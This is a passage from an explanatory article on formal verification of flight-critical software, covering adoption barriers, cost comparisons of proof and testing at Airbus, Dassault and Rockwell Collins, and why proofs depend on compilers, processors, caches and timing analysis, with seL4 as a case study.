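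The tool turned the specifications of three functions into 265 statements to prove. It proved 243 (92%), ran out of time on 15 and left 7 undecided. All 15 timeouts came from the function that converts voltages into temperatures. Its natural specification uses an exponential, which the tool did not support, and proofs with a simpler approximation did not finish. The tool could not analyze the fourth function because that function reads the hardware through non-standard extensions of C.

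Writing the specifications was also difficult. The monitoring function counts disagreements in a variable that other parts of the program cannot access, including the file that held Dordowsky's specifications. Dordowsky worked around this by adding "ghost" variables, which exist only for the proof, and updating them to match the real ones. This exposed details that good programming practice hides. The assertions and loop annotations were about as long as the code, or longer.

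The exercise revealed several ambiguous or misleading passages in the written requirements, although the code was correct in those places. Dordowsky recommended the method only for the parts of highly critical software that need extra scrutiny, and with an experienced consultant available. The trial was small, and its tools are now more than a decade old. A later version could add the missing support for the exponential, but hidden state and hardware access are normal features of embedded software.

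### Obstacles that money does not easily remove

Often nobody has written requirements precise enough to prove the software against. The BAE Systems team had no documented requirements for individual functions, and 11 of the 29 people in the study by Brugger and colleagues said that proof works only where requirements are well defined. A company can pay someone to write the requirements, but only if its engineers can agree on what the software should do.

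Tools also often lack support for parts of a programming language. Nine of the 29 had to change their code because a tool could not handle features such as floating-point numbers or several pointers to the same data. Flight control depends on floating-point arithmetic. When Rockwell Collins applied model checking to a component that computes commands for six control surfaces, the engineers had to convert its floating-point numbers to integers. They found five design errors, but the conversion lost precision, so a check that found no error did not prove that the original design had none.

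A component with many possible states is not necessarily hard to verify. Miller describes a window manager, the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display. One of its five components had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states, but a model checker could handle it because every variable was either on/off or a choice from a short list. The model checker used formulas that each described a huge set of states, so it did not have to visit them one at a time. The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. Large numerical calculations and components that run without a common clock are much harder for model checkers.

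Automatic tools also produce warnings that people must sort out. Li and colleagues collected more than 160,000 warnings from several analysis tools, 40,000 of them in library code. Reading them all at one minute each would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Results also varied between tools. On one small file with known bugs, one formal tool gave 17 warnings, another gave one, and a third gave none.

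Tool qualification adds work even after a proof succeeds. A developer qualifies a tool for particular settings on a particular kind of machine, and Brahmi and colleagues report that the number of combinations to document and retest can grow very quickly. Airbus had to keep obsolete computers running for older projects or pay to move the tools to new computers.

### What people in the field say

In *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, Davis (2013) interviewed 31 people at nine US aerospace organizations, including Boeing, NASA and the FAA, about what limits the use of formal methods. The accompanying poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, gives the number of responses in each category. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) asked 130 experts to choose from a list of limiting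 factors.

| Study | Sample | Most common barrier | Cost as a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 31 people | Education: 27 of 120 responses | 6 of 120 responses |
| Garavel and colleagues | 130 experts | Engineers lack training: 71.5% | 26.9% |
| Brugger and colleagues | 29 interviews | Expertise: 19 people | 10 people raised cost against benefit |

In Davis's study, cost ranked last among nine categories of barriers to using formal methods. Tools had 20 responses, the industrial environment (mostly schedules, contracts and staff changes) had 16, and certification had 11. Some interviewees said that authorities gave no credit for formal methods or were reluctant to change, and there was doubt about whether certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court. DO-333 was still new at the time, so complaints about credit may be less common now.

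Of the experts Garavel and colleagues surveyed, 66.9% blamed the limitations and poor maintenance of academic tools, 62.3% blamed developers' reluctance to change how they work, and 46.9% blamed poor integration with certification. Cost ranked twelfth of the 17 named factors. The cost option was worded "too costly, with no perceived immediate added value", so an expert who considered proof costly but valuable had reason not to choose it.

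These results are evidence against the common claim that cost alone explains the limited use of proof, but they probably understate how much cost matters. Davis classed the complaint that formal analysis takes too long under the industrial environment, but time costs money, as do training and better tools. Most of the respondents also weren't the people who pay. Davis interviewed 14 experts and only three managers of users, and 11 of the 31 people worked for her own employer, Rockwell Collins. In the study by Brugger and colleagues, 17 of the 30 participants helped develop tools that they used, though one of them still called proof "ridiculously expensive".

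If proofs were free to write, engineers could ignore many of the barriers, such as slow proving and the shortage of specialists. They would still need precise requirements, tools that handle the program's arithmetic and an authority willing to accept the result. Cost in a broad sense explains most of why aircraft makers prove only some components, but the expense of writing proofs explains only part of it.

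### Habit and tooling

Some advocates reply that aircraft makers could already prove much more at a reasonable cost, and that habit and awkward tools hold them back. The best evidence comes from Rockwell Collins. Miller reports that every system the company examined had large parts suitable for model checking, and that engineers could learn the simpler tools with a couple of days' training and some continued help. The developers of the window manager began checking their own properties once a program could translate their designs for the model checker in minutes. By the end, they were running checks after every design change.

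In another project, one team tested part of the flight software of an unmanned aircraft and another team model-checked the same part. The model-checking team found 12 errors, while the testers found none despite spending almost 50% more time. Miller cautions that the testing was not comprehensive. Three of the 12 errors concerned features that the developers had not yet built, and none of those that Lockheed Martin graded for severity could affect the safety of flight.

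Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, interviewed seven users of Dezyne, a commercial tool that combines programming with model checking. The users reported little disruption to existing work, and they handled large systems by dividing them into smaller parts. But they all worked at companies that had already adopted the tool, none of which made aircraft, and they still had difficulty with complex algorithms. The reply is therefore strongest for the logic of modes, displays and backup systems, and weaker for numerical code and full functional correctness.

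Habit also has economic causes. Miller writes that once a company has trained hundreds of engineers and the authorities have accepted its process, the company changes that process only for very compelling reasons. Much of the work of learning to use proof also falls on the first project that tries it. Rockwell Collins spent roughly 3,400 hours verifying the microcode of one processor, the AAMP5, and proved 11 instructions. On its next, the AAMP-FV, it proved 57 in roughly 2,200 hours. The time per proved instruction fell from 308 hours to 38, but this exaggerates the improvement, because the AAMP5 hours included specifying 108 instructions and the AAMP-FV was a simpler design made with proof in mind. A manager responsible for only the first project would see the 3,400 hours but none of the later savings.

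## When is proof cheaper than testing?

Companies that keep using proof may see savings that cannot be seen in a single project. Airbus has used proof in place of some tests since 2002, and Dassault Aviation has published an estimate of how much proof saves with each software release.

The Airbus work grew out of late-1990s trials of Caveat, a proof tool for C programs developed by the French atomic energy commission (CEA). *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) set the commercial condition at the start that proof had to replace, rather than add to, the most tedious and expensive phases of testing.

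There is reason to think proof could be cheaper than testing. To test a C function, an engineer works out test cases, writes and debugs a test program, runs it on test hardware, and analyzes the results. To prove the function, the engineer writes down the property, runs the tool, and analyzes the result, and doesn't need test hardware.

One trial used proof on a function that checks files before an onboard computer loads them. The team proved 20 properties, such as that loading stops if a file name exceeds 49 characters, and estimated the time saved at around 20%. Ordinary software engineers needed a week's training. However, the 20% comes from a single function, and the team included the proof tool's developers.

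### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus calls its method unit proof because it replaces unit tests, which check one C function at a time. For the function *limit*, which keeps an elevator command between −20 and 20 degrees, it would go like this:

1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as a contract. The result may depend only on *r*, the precondition is that *r* is a number, and the postconditions give the three cases.
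2. A programmer writes the C function.
3. An engineer sets up the proof, with simple stand-ins for any other functions that the code calls. The tool works out which data the code reads and writes, and the engineer compares this with the design.
4. The tool tries to prove that the code meets each postcondition.
5. The engineer analyzes any failures. If the programmer typed *r* > 25 instead of *r* > 20, the part left unproved points to a counterexample, such as *r* = 22. Tests at 30, −30 and 0 would all have passed. If the code is right and the tool merely failed to find a proof, the engineer completes it interactively.
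6. Engineers check that the compiler preserved the proved properties in the object code.

Airbus still tests the assembled software against its high-level requirements, which are written in ordinary language, and tests its timing and use of the hardware.

According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof has replaced some testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. Miller reports that on the A380 these parts included much of the flight control and guidance unit. DO-178B was still in force, so Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative method of compliance.

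Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus certification expert, report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the additional checks on object code. They give no hours or percentages. They attribute the savings mainly to easier maintenance, which is plausible. When a function changes, Airbus's process tool reruns the proofs automatically, and engineers only need to look at those that fail. With handwritten tests, someone has to work out new inputs and expected results, and a colleague has to review them.

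Airbus could not extend this saving to whole avionics programs. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that such a program meets its requirements. They also noted that dropping software tests removes a chance to find hardware defects, because Airbus usually develops hardware and software together for a new aircraft and runs the tests on the new hardware.

### The price of automation

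By 2010 Caveat was obsolete, though it still proved 96% of the statements automatically. Its intended replacement was Frama-C, another CEA tool. According to *From 80% to 99%*, a CEA talk about the project (Correnson 2017), Frama-C automated less than half of the proofs in its first trial on Airbus code in 2011. Engineers would have had to write most of the rest by hand in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

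The share of statements that a tool can prove automatically can determine whether proof is cheaper than testing. Suppose a program requires 10,000 statements to be proved, and an engineer spends an hour on each one the tool cannot prove. If the tool proves 96% of them, engineers spend 400 hours on the rest. If it proves 50%, they spend 5,000.

CEA and Airbus worked through the failures one module at a time. The table summarizes Correnson's results for 15 modules of Airbus code.

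| Year | Automation in the worst module | Automation in the median module | Fully automatic modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 35% | 89% | 1 |
| 2014 | 81% | 99% | 6 |
| 2016 | 90% | 100% | 9 |

The partnership lasted from 2010 to 2017, with three CEA researchers assigned to the effort in 2014, and a support contract followed. Comparing the cost of proving a function with the cost of testing it leaves out these costs. Airbus can spread them over several aircraft, but a company with one product cannot.

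### The 2018 redesign

Proof had a limited effect on Airbus's overall costs, even with good tools. Brahmi and colleagues explain that designers still wrote low-level requirements as informal pseudocode, so engineers spent a lot of effort preparing inputs for the proof tools. Meanwhile, verification had grown to about 70% of development cost.

Airbus therefore redesigned the process around a formal language for low-level requirements. An engineer writes each requirement once, and a compiler turns it into either a contract for the proof tool or most of a test program. One contract covers a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. It requires the code to read the hardware's status register exactly once and return "busy", "error" or "OK" depending on two bits. Frama-C proved automatically that the function meets this contract. For the software component that contains the function,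 people wrote 22% of the design, code and verification data, and tools generated the rest.

In 2018, Airbus was using the process on two medium-sized projects. Unit proof could verify about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. If the other 10% of proofs are spread evenly across the code, roughly 80% of the code needs neither a unit test nor an interactive proof.

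Brahmi and colleagues were "very confident" of a 50% productivity gain in design and unit verification, but they had no definite measurements. Their forecast also fell short of Airbus's original target of cutting the cost of those phases by 75%. Proof would not account for all of the gain, because the new process also generates test programs, and testers now supply only the input values.

As testing gets cheaper, proof has to cost less to compete with it. Sun and colleagues used a model checker to generate tests from formal low-level requirements, aiming to replace tests that engineers write by hand. *Alternative DO-178C Verification Workflow for Enhanced Productivity* (Dormoy and Dion, 2025) describes a commercial design tool, SCADE, that generates low-level tests automatically. A company that has written its requirements formally can therefore save money by generating tests from them, without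 proving anything.

### Robustness analysis at Dassault

Dassault's case is the best documented, though it does not compare proof with testing. Since 2004, a group there has experimented with proof on the flight control software of Falcon business jets. A code generator produces the C code from a graphical model, and the programs average about 50,000 lines.

The group wanted to show that the software handles abnormal inputs. The model contains a few hundred assertions, mostly limits on the values that library functions may receive. For instance, a square-root function should never receive a negative number. Dassault had judged tests for broken assertions costly and inconclusive, so control engineers instead checked design rules and argued by hand that no input could break an assertion. This took about a person-month, and they had to repeat it for every release.

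Two parts of Frama-C now share the task. Abstract interpretation proves about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof handles the rest.

An expert in static analysis, working with someone who knows the model, needs roughly a person-month to set up the analysis. The hard part is finding a few extra assertions about the results of complicated numerical functions. The engineers who verify the model can then rerun and update the analysis themselves until a substantial change in an algorithm forces them to revisit those assertions. Moy and Ledinot estimate that this saves about a person-month per release.

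### How many releases does it take?

If proof costs *S* to set up and saves *s* on each release, the net saving after *N* releases is *N* × *s* − *S*, so proof breaks even after *S* ÷ *s* releases.

For Dassault, *S* and *s* are both one person-month, so the first release only recovers the setup cost. Ten releases save nine person-months. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows use invented figures for more expensive setups.

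| Setup (person-months) | Saving per release (person-months) | Releases to break even | Net saving after 10 releases (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | −2 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 24 | −7 |

Setup could realistically take more than Dassault's one person-month, which covers an analysis script and some assertions but not training, tool qualification or the years the expert spent learning the method. If these brought the total to 12 person-months, a company with two releases a year would take six years to break even.

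The saving per release is the cost of the old check minus the cost of updating and rerunning the proof. If one release in four changes an algorithm and takes half a person-month of expert work, the average saving falls from 1 person-month to 0.875, and a setup cost of 12 person-months takes 14 releases to recover instead of 12. If the company keeps doing the old check as well, the saving is negative and the setup cost is never recovered, because the proof only adds work.

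Several products can share part of the setup work. Suppose a company spends 24 person-months on tools and training, plus one person-month for each aircraft type, and saves one person-month with every release. With four types and ten releases of each, it spends 28 person-months and saves 40. With one type, it spends 25 and saves 10. A tool that is a good investment for Airbus can therefore be a bad one for a small supplier.

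### Rockwell Collins and early errors

Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, mainly sought a different kind of saving, by finding design errors before anyone wrote or tested the code. Brat's *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, an overview of NASA's research on verification and validation, reports that 80–90% of faults arise between requirements and coding, but that the usual process catches 96% of faults in testing. Fixing a fault at that stage may require engineers to redesign, recode and retest.

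One of the company's first model-checking projects was on the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets. Its mode logic, which decides which flight modes are active, had 36 modes and 488 transitions between them. The model checker could verify a property in seconds. The project found 26 errors in an early version, 17 of them through the model checker. The system's engineers judged that reviews and tests could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed one more.

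Automatic translation kept down the cost of verifying the FCS 5000. A program converted the engineers' design diagrams into input for the model checker, so Rockwell Collins did not have to write a second description or keep it up to date. When the company verified the AAMP5 processor, people wrote and reviewed the formal descriptions by hand. This took 2,274 of the roughly 3,400 hours, while the proofs took about 800.

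Miller believes that such verification repays its cost many times over by avoiding rework, but he does not give the hours spent on the FCS 5000 or the rework avoided. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the trial that set testers against model checkers on a drone's flight software, but accounts of it differ on how much time the testers spent. Miller writes that they spent "almost half again as much time" as the model checkers, but an earlier account omits "again", which would mean they spent only about half as much. Miller's version makes more sense, because both accounts give the hours as a reason to expect more from the testers.

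### SPARK

SPARK is a restricted version of the programming language Ada, with contracts that tools can check. In *Correctness by Construction*, Amey repeats a common estimate that level A software costs five times as much to develop as non-critical software, and attributes much of the difference to the required test coverage. Amey worked for Praxis, the company behind SPARK. If the estimate is right, a method that reduces coverage testing could save a lot of money.

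The most cited SPARK project is the mission computer of the C-130J, a Lockheed military transport aircraft. At a workshop in 2000, speakers credited SPARK and the methods around it with a fourfold gain in productivity and with code ten times better than the norm for level A. However, Lockheed originally did no proofs on this software, so the gains must have come from the restricted language, simpler checks and other changes in method. When engineers later applied SPARK's proof tools, proof cost less than the other static analyses of the code, but this comparison does not include testing.

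Evidence about proof itself comes from SHOLIS, the ship and helicopter system that took 19 person-years. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues describe about 150 proofs of the specification and design, filling 500 pages, and about 9,000 statements to prove about the code. The specification proofs found faults more efficiently than any phase of testing, but they also came first, when the easiest faults were still there to find. The developers used formal methods because British defence standards required them, not because proof was cheaper.

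### The missing evidence

Nobody seems to have developed the same certified aircraft software twice, once with proof and once with tests, and followed both versions through several years of changes. NASA ran a controlled experiment in which people debugged Mars rover software with either analysis tools or conventional tests. The experiment covered nearly 400 hours of work, far too little to show the costs of certification and maintenance.

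Published budgets are also scarce. Airbus reports less effort without saying how much less, and Dassault gives round numbers. Brat notes that NASA could not try its own code analyzer on commercial flight systems and had to use NASA software and open-source drone controllers. The Airbus and Dassault papers do not contain the 30–50% range of savings that some summaries attribute to formal verification in avionics. The nearest figures are the 20% from one function in 1999 and the 50% that Airbus expected in 2018.

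Nearly all the favorable evidence comes from people who built the tools or introduced them at their companies, and companies that try proof and abandon it have little reason to write about it. Chapman, also of Praxis, is unusual in describing a "less successful project" alongside three successful ones. The evidence therefore shows that proof can save money, but not how often it does.

### The conditions under which proof pays

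Proof was probably affordable at Airbus and Dassault, though it cost so much for seL4, because unit proof deals with one function at a time and a tool finds nearly all the proofs. The seL4 team had to prove facts about the whole kernel, largely by hand.

That level of automation depends on the code. The 1999 version of Caveat could not handle function pointers, recursion or several names for the same data, but coding rules for critical avionics already excluded these features. The loops were also simple, such as a search through an array. In the 2018 process, Airbus uses unit tests for assembly language and for C code that does not suit the proof tool. A company whose code is less restricted would have to rewrite it or do more of the proof by hand.

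Frequent releases matter most when proof is expensive to set up. Dassault would have gained nothing from proof if it had released its software only once, but when flight software changes every few months, the savings can cover even a year of preparation.

Finally, the company has to stop doing the work that the proof replaces. Where DO-178C requires that work, the certification authority must first accept the proof in its place. Until it does, the company pays for both the proofs and the tests.

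## Why does a proof depend on the hardware?

A proof about software relies on a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. Airbus and Dassault recover the cost of proof over years of releases, and in that time the processor may change as well as the program. If the new processor differs from the model, the proof may no longer apply to the aircraft, even though the mathematics is still correct.

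### Source code

C lets each compiler set the size of an ordinary integer, usually to suit the processor, so the same program can behave differently on different hardware. Suppose the flight computer works in hundredths of a degree, so it multiplies each requested elevator angle by 100 before calling *limit*. A faulty request for 500 degrees becomes 50,000. A 32-bit integer can hold this, and *limit* cuts it to 20 degrees. A 16-bit integer holds at most 32,767, so on a 16-bit processor the product typically wraps round to −15,536. *Limit* then returns −20 degrees, which is full deflection in the wrong direction. Moving the program from a 32-bit to a 16-bit processor therefore invalidates a proof that it responds correctly to excessive requests, though the proof that the command stays within 20 degrees still holds.

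Processors also differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number. If one computer sends 258 as the bytes 1 and 2, a computer with the opposite order reads them as 513. A proof about code that receives these bytes has to assume one order or the other.

### The compiler

A proof about C code carries over to the object code only if the compiler preserved the program's meaning. At level A, engineers usually show this by source-to-object traceability, in which they match the machine instructions to the source code and verify any extra instructions separately. These extra instructions depend on the processor. If it has no floating-point hardware, for example, the compiler inserts calls to library routines that do the arithmetic in software. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, note that such calls appear only in the later phases of compilation. Switching to such a processor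 therefore adds unverified code even though the C source is unchanged.

Optimisation makes it harder to match object code to source code because it reorders, merges and deletes instructions. Avionics developers have therefore tended to disable almost all of it, according to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021). Souyris and colleagues describe two stronger kinds of argument that Airbus was considering in 2009. A translation validator proves after each compilation that the object code matches the source. The developers of a certified compiler prove once that its output always matches its input.

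CompCert is a certified C compiler that translates a program in a series of steps. Its developers used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that these steps preserve the program's behavior. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people engineer large proofs, reports that only 13% of CompCert's original 35,000 lines did the compiling. When researchers tested compilers with randomly generated programs, they found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

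CompCert is attractive for avionics because it can optimise code without weakening the link to the source. The survey cites its use on flight control software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes CompCert as part of an avionics tool chain and notes that programmers can use it without doing any proofs.

CompCert's guarantee holds only if the C program has no undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. According to Urban and Miné, Astrée shows that the source has no such errors, and CompCert then ensures that the properties proved about the source with Astrée and Frama-C also hold for the object code.

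Some parts of CompCert are also unproved. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes one that affects Framatome, which uses CompCert in a control platform for nuclear power plants. When a C program copies a data structure, CompCert keeps the copy as a single built-in operation through all the intermediate steps, then an unverified piece of the compiler expands it into machine instructions. Framatome's generated programs contain long runs of these copies, and the code is slow because the optimisations cannot improve them. Berard and Kreckel wrote a proved step that expands the copies earlier, and another that merges neighbouring ones. These steps address the slow code and shrink the part of the compiler that users must trust.

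Performance was also a problem for seL4. Its developers adapted the kernel so that CompCert could compile it, but the result was too slow, so they use GCC with a translation validator instead. As Heiser explains in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), the validator converts both the C code and the object code into a common language, then uses automatic solvers to prove that they match, one short stretch at a time. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the processor's word size, so moving from 32 to 64 bits was a substantial research problem.

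The proof still depends on the processor with either approach. A certified compiler needs a proved translation for each instruction set it supports, and a validator needs a formal model of each one.

### Inside the processor

An instruction set defines what each machine instruction does, and a proof about object code assumes that the chip follows this definition. Heiser (2026) notes that formal definitions now exist for both Arm and RISC-V, but that nothing guarantees a given chip conforms to them. The best-known example of a chip that didn't follow its instruction set is Intel's Pentium, which in 1994 turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions. A program that used division could have produced wrong results on that chip even if its proof was correct.

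Manufacturers publish lists of known processor defects, called errata. In *Microprocessor Evaluations for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Applications*, a 2006 report for the FAA, Mahapatra and Ahmad warn that a manual may describe a feature wrongly without the error appearing in these lists. Some chips also contain undocumented logic that the manufacturer uses for its own testing. Manufacturers issue minor revisions of a processor, called steppings. A new stepping can fix one defect and introduce another, so even a replacement with the same name may break an assumption the proof relies on.

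Other assumptions concern memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to its core. It also keeps recent address translations, which record where a program's data is in physical memory. When the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program, it must clear the old translation, or the program may still be able to reach the page. Different processors need different instructions to manage the cache and translations. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists correct management of both among the proofs' assumptions.

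Errors do occur in the parts of a system that the proofs assume to be correct. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one that affected every earlier version of the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors when the kernel's support for virtual machines was off. A program could keep an old permission for a page that the kernel had since removed, and use it to request cache maintenance on that page. The kernel crashed because it did not check that the page was still there. Verified versions had the same bug, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The release also fixed a bug on Arm that leaked one register's contents between programs. That bug was in the code for switching between programs, which the proofs also assume to be correct.

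### The board and its devices

Two boards with the same instruction set can still need different proofs. Devices signal the processor with numbered interrupts, and seL4 rejects any number above the highest one on the board. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) shows how this highest number gets into the proof. The C source calls it *maxIRQ*, but a standard preprocessing step replaces that name with a number, such as 187, before the prover receives the code. On a board with a different interrupt controller the number changes, so the prover receives a different program. Memory addresses cause the same problem.

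Some devices write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proofs assume that there are no such devices or they behave properly. If an engineer adds such a network card, a bug in its driver could make the card overwrite the kernel. Many boards have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the kernel's verified configurations takes it into account.

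### What survives a new processor

The table shows what typically happens to a proved property when the C source stays the same but the processor changes.

| Proved property | After a change of processor |
|---|---|
| *Limit* returns a value between −20 and 20 | Survives at source level |
| No calculation overflows | Survives if integers keep their sizes |
| Rounding errors stay small | Survives if the new processor rounds in the same way |
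| Object code matches the source | Needs a new proof if the object code changes |
| Programs cannot reach each other's memory | Logic of permissions mostly survives, but the part about address translation may not |
| The code finishes in time | Does not survive, even if the object code is identical |

The last property is the most fragile because, as Heiser notes, instruction sets omit timing by design. Two chips can run the same object code and produce the same results, but one can take several times as long.

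### How to bound execution time

A flight control program has to produce its command before the next cycle begins. Running it many times and recording the longest time is not enough, because the slowest combination of inputs and processor states may never occur during the tests. A static analyser instead computes a bound on the worst-case execution time that covers every run. Airbus uses one called aiT. *Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2007) describes its stages, which are roughly these:

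1. Reconstruct the control-flow graph from the object code. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor always executes from start to finish. Each edge is a possible move from one block to another.
2. Work out the possible values of registers and addresses, and the maximum number of passes through each loop. One loop without a limit makes the whole bound infinite.
3. Calculate the longest time for each block, using models of the cache and the pipeline. The pipeline is the part of the processor that overlaps the execution of successive instructions.
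4. Find the path through the graph with the largest total.

Suppose that in *limit* each test takes 3 cycles, returning a fixed value takes 2, and returning *r* takes 1. If *r* is above 20, the program makes only the first test and takes 3 + 2 = 5 cycles. Otherwise it makes both tests, and takes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 cycles if *r* is below −20 or 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 if it isn't. The worst case is therefore 8 cycles.

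Larger programs have too many paths to list, so the analyser gives each block *i* a time *cᵢ* and an unknown count *xᵢ*. It then finds the largest possible value of *c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …*, given that the program leaves each block as often as it enters it and that no loop exceeds its limit. This value may come from a path that the program can never take, such as one that requires the aircraft to be both on the ground and in flight. The bound is then safe but too high, unless someone adds constraints that exclude such paths.

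The cache model tracks which memory blocks must be in the cache at each point in the program and which may be. Reading a block that must be there is certain to be fast, and reading one that cannot be there is certain to be slow. For any other block, the analyser has to allow for both.

Timing bounds depend on an accurate model of the hardware. aiT includes models of the processor and its memory controller, so it needs a new model for a new chip. Hölscher and colleagues built an open-source analyser for two cheap microcontrollers, and they had to reverse-engineer the instruction caches because the manufacturers had not documented them. They point out that the analyser cannot detect an error in such a model, and that the error affects every bound.

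### The same code with a different cache

In this invented example, a program corrects sensor readings using a table that fills 32 blocks of memory. It reads every block once in each of ten passes, for a total of 320 reads. Each read comes with 20 cycles of other work. The processor runs at 100 million cycles per second, and the program must finish in 200 microseconds, or 20,000 cycles. A read takes 1 cycle if the block is in the cache and 100 if it comes from main memory.

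The old processor's cache has room for 64 blocks, so it holds the whole table. In the worst case the cache contains none of the table at the start. The first pass then needs 32 slow reads, and the other nine passes make 288 fast ones:

32 × (100 + 20) + 288 × (1 + 20) = 9,888 cycles, or 99 microseconds.

The new processor's cache has room for only 16 blocks, and each memory block has just one place where it can go. Blocks 1 and 17 share a place, as do blocks 2 and 18, and so on. Each block therefore pushes out its partner before the program needs the partner again, and every read is slow:

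320 × (100 + 20) = 38,400 cycles, or 384 microseconds.

The program now misses its deadline, although its instructions and results are the same. Even if the new processor did everything 50% faster, the program would still take 256 microseconds.

The bound can also rise when the typical run time does not. Suppose the new cache holds 64 blocks but chooses at random which one to discard. Most runs might take about as long as before, but the analyser could not rule out that each block had been discarded by the time the program returned to it, so the bound would again be 38,400 cycles.

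Mahapatra and Ahmad list other features that make timing hard to predict. Interrupts can disturb the cache at any moment, and a wrongly predicted branch stalls the pipeline. Some processors also execute instructions out of order, so a fast read can sometimes make the whole program slower. Anyone analysing the timing of such a processor therefore cannot assume that slow reads are the worst case. Designers can turn some of these features off, lock selected data in the cache, or empty the cache whenever the processor switches programs. Turning off the cache makes timing more predictable but gives up much of the new processor's speed.

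### What happened to seL4's timing analysis

In 2011, researchers completed a full timing analysis of seL4 on an Arm processor. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) explains why it later lapsed. Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, the analysis tool lost its maintainers, and the kernel changed. Arm later resumed publishing the timings for its simpler processors, but by then the old results were useless.

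Sillitoe and colleagues have adapted another tool to analyse seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V. A recent graduate with no experience in the field needed five to six months of full-time work to get the tool to process the whole kernel. The kernel has about 3,200 basic blocks, but the tool analyses each block separately for every chain of calls that leads to it, which gives 1.5 million cases. The final calculation has 3.1 million unknowns and 5.9 million constraints, and a complete run takes about three hours.

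The timing analysis does not yet give a usable bound, although Heiser describes it as re-established. It uses placeholder times for instructions and memory, and assumes that no loop runs more than ten times. It gives 21 million cycles for the slowest entry to the kernel, a figure that Sillitoe and colleagues call "fairly meaningless" for now. To get real values, they are simulating each unit of an open-source processor, recording the longest delay, and then using a model checker to prove that the unit can never take longer. They expect to finish in early 2027. They can analyze the units this way because the processor's design is public, whereas an aircraft supplier using a commercial chip would usually depend on what the manufacturer discloses.

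### Several cores on one chip

Multicore chips run several programs at once, and those programs usually share the path to main memory. Suppose the program with the correction table runs on one of four cores, which take turns to use a shared bus. Each transfer takes 100 cycles, so a slow read may have to wait for three other transfers and take 400 cycles. If the program has the old 64-block cache to itself, the bound is

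32 × (400 + 20) + 288 × (1 + 20) = 19,488 cycles, or 195 microseconds.

This is only 5 microseconds inside the deadline. If the cores share the cache as well, the other programs can push out the table at any time, and every read may be slow:

320 × (400 + 20) = 134,400 cycles, or 1,344 microseconds.

The program would still take no more than 99 microseconds when tested alone. If the bus gave the other cores priority instead of having all the cores take turns, the program's running time might have no upper bound.

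An engineer can lower these bounds by finding out how often the other programs use memory. But the bounds then depend on those programs, so a change to a maintenance program could invalidate the timing evidence for flight control. This weakens partitioning, because developers can no longer verify each program separately. If the hardware allows it, an engineer can instead divide the cache among the cores and limit each core's use of the bus. Regulators have issued guidance on multicore interference.

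Multiple cores also complicate proofs that aren't about timing. The seL4 proofs cover only one core, so they can assume that nothing else changes the kernel's data in the middle of an operation. If two cores ran the kernel at once, each could change data the other was using. The developers are now verifying a version for several cores.

### How much of seL4 carries over

The seL4 project provides the best public record of how far a proof can be moved between machines. Its developers have worked on this for more than a decade. Andronick (2019) writes in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* that "the seL4 proof" is really several proofs of different properties, about versions of the kernel for different hardware.

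"Verified seL4" can mean quite different things on different computers. For the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board, the proofs cover the C code, the object code and the isolation of programs from each other. For 64-bit x86 processors, the proofs cover the C code, except for a fast route that the kernel uses for common messages, and do not cover the object code.

Until recently, few boards had any proof. Klein (2023) counted 6 of 32 in *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs*, and McInerney (2024) reported 18 of 32 in *seL4 verification*. By mid-2026, the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* listed proof configurations for 29 of 38, not counting simulators.

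| Instruction set | Platforms | With a proof configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 27 | 27 |
| RISC-V | 9 | 1 |
| x86 | 2 | 1 |

The rise came mostly from making the proofs more general, not from repeating them for each board. A proof can use a name for the highest interrupt number instead of the number 187, and rely only on stated conditions, such as a memory address being a multiple of some power of two. The proof then holds for every board that meets the conditions, and software can check the conditions automatically when someone builds the kernel. Klein cautions that a person must still confirm that the values describe the real board, which is usually easier to do by testing.

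This works well for numbers. It is harder for features that add or remove code, such as floating-point hardware, and it does not bridge the gap between instruction sets. The published estimates of effort reflect these differences:

| Change | Estimated effort |
|---|---|
| Similar 32-bit Arm board, with a few different constants (2020) | 1–2 hours to a few days |
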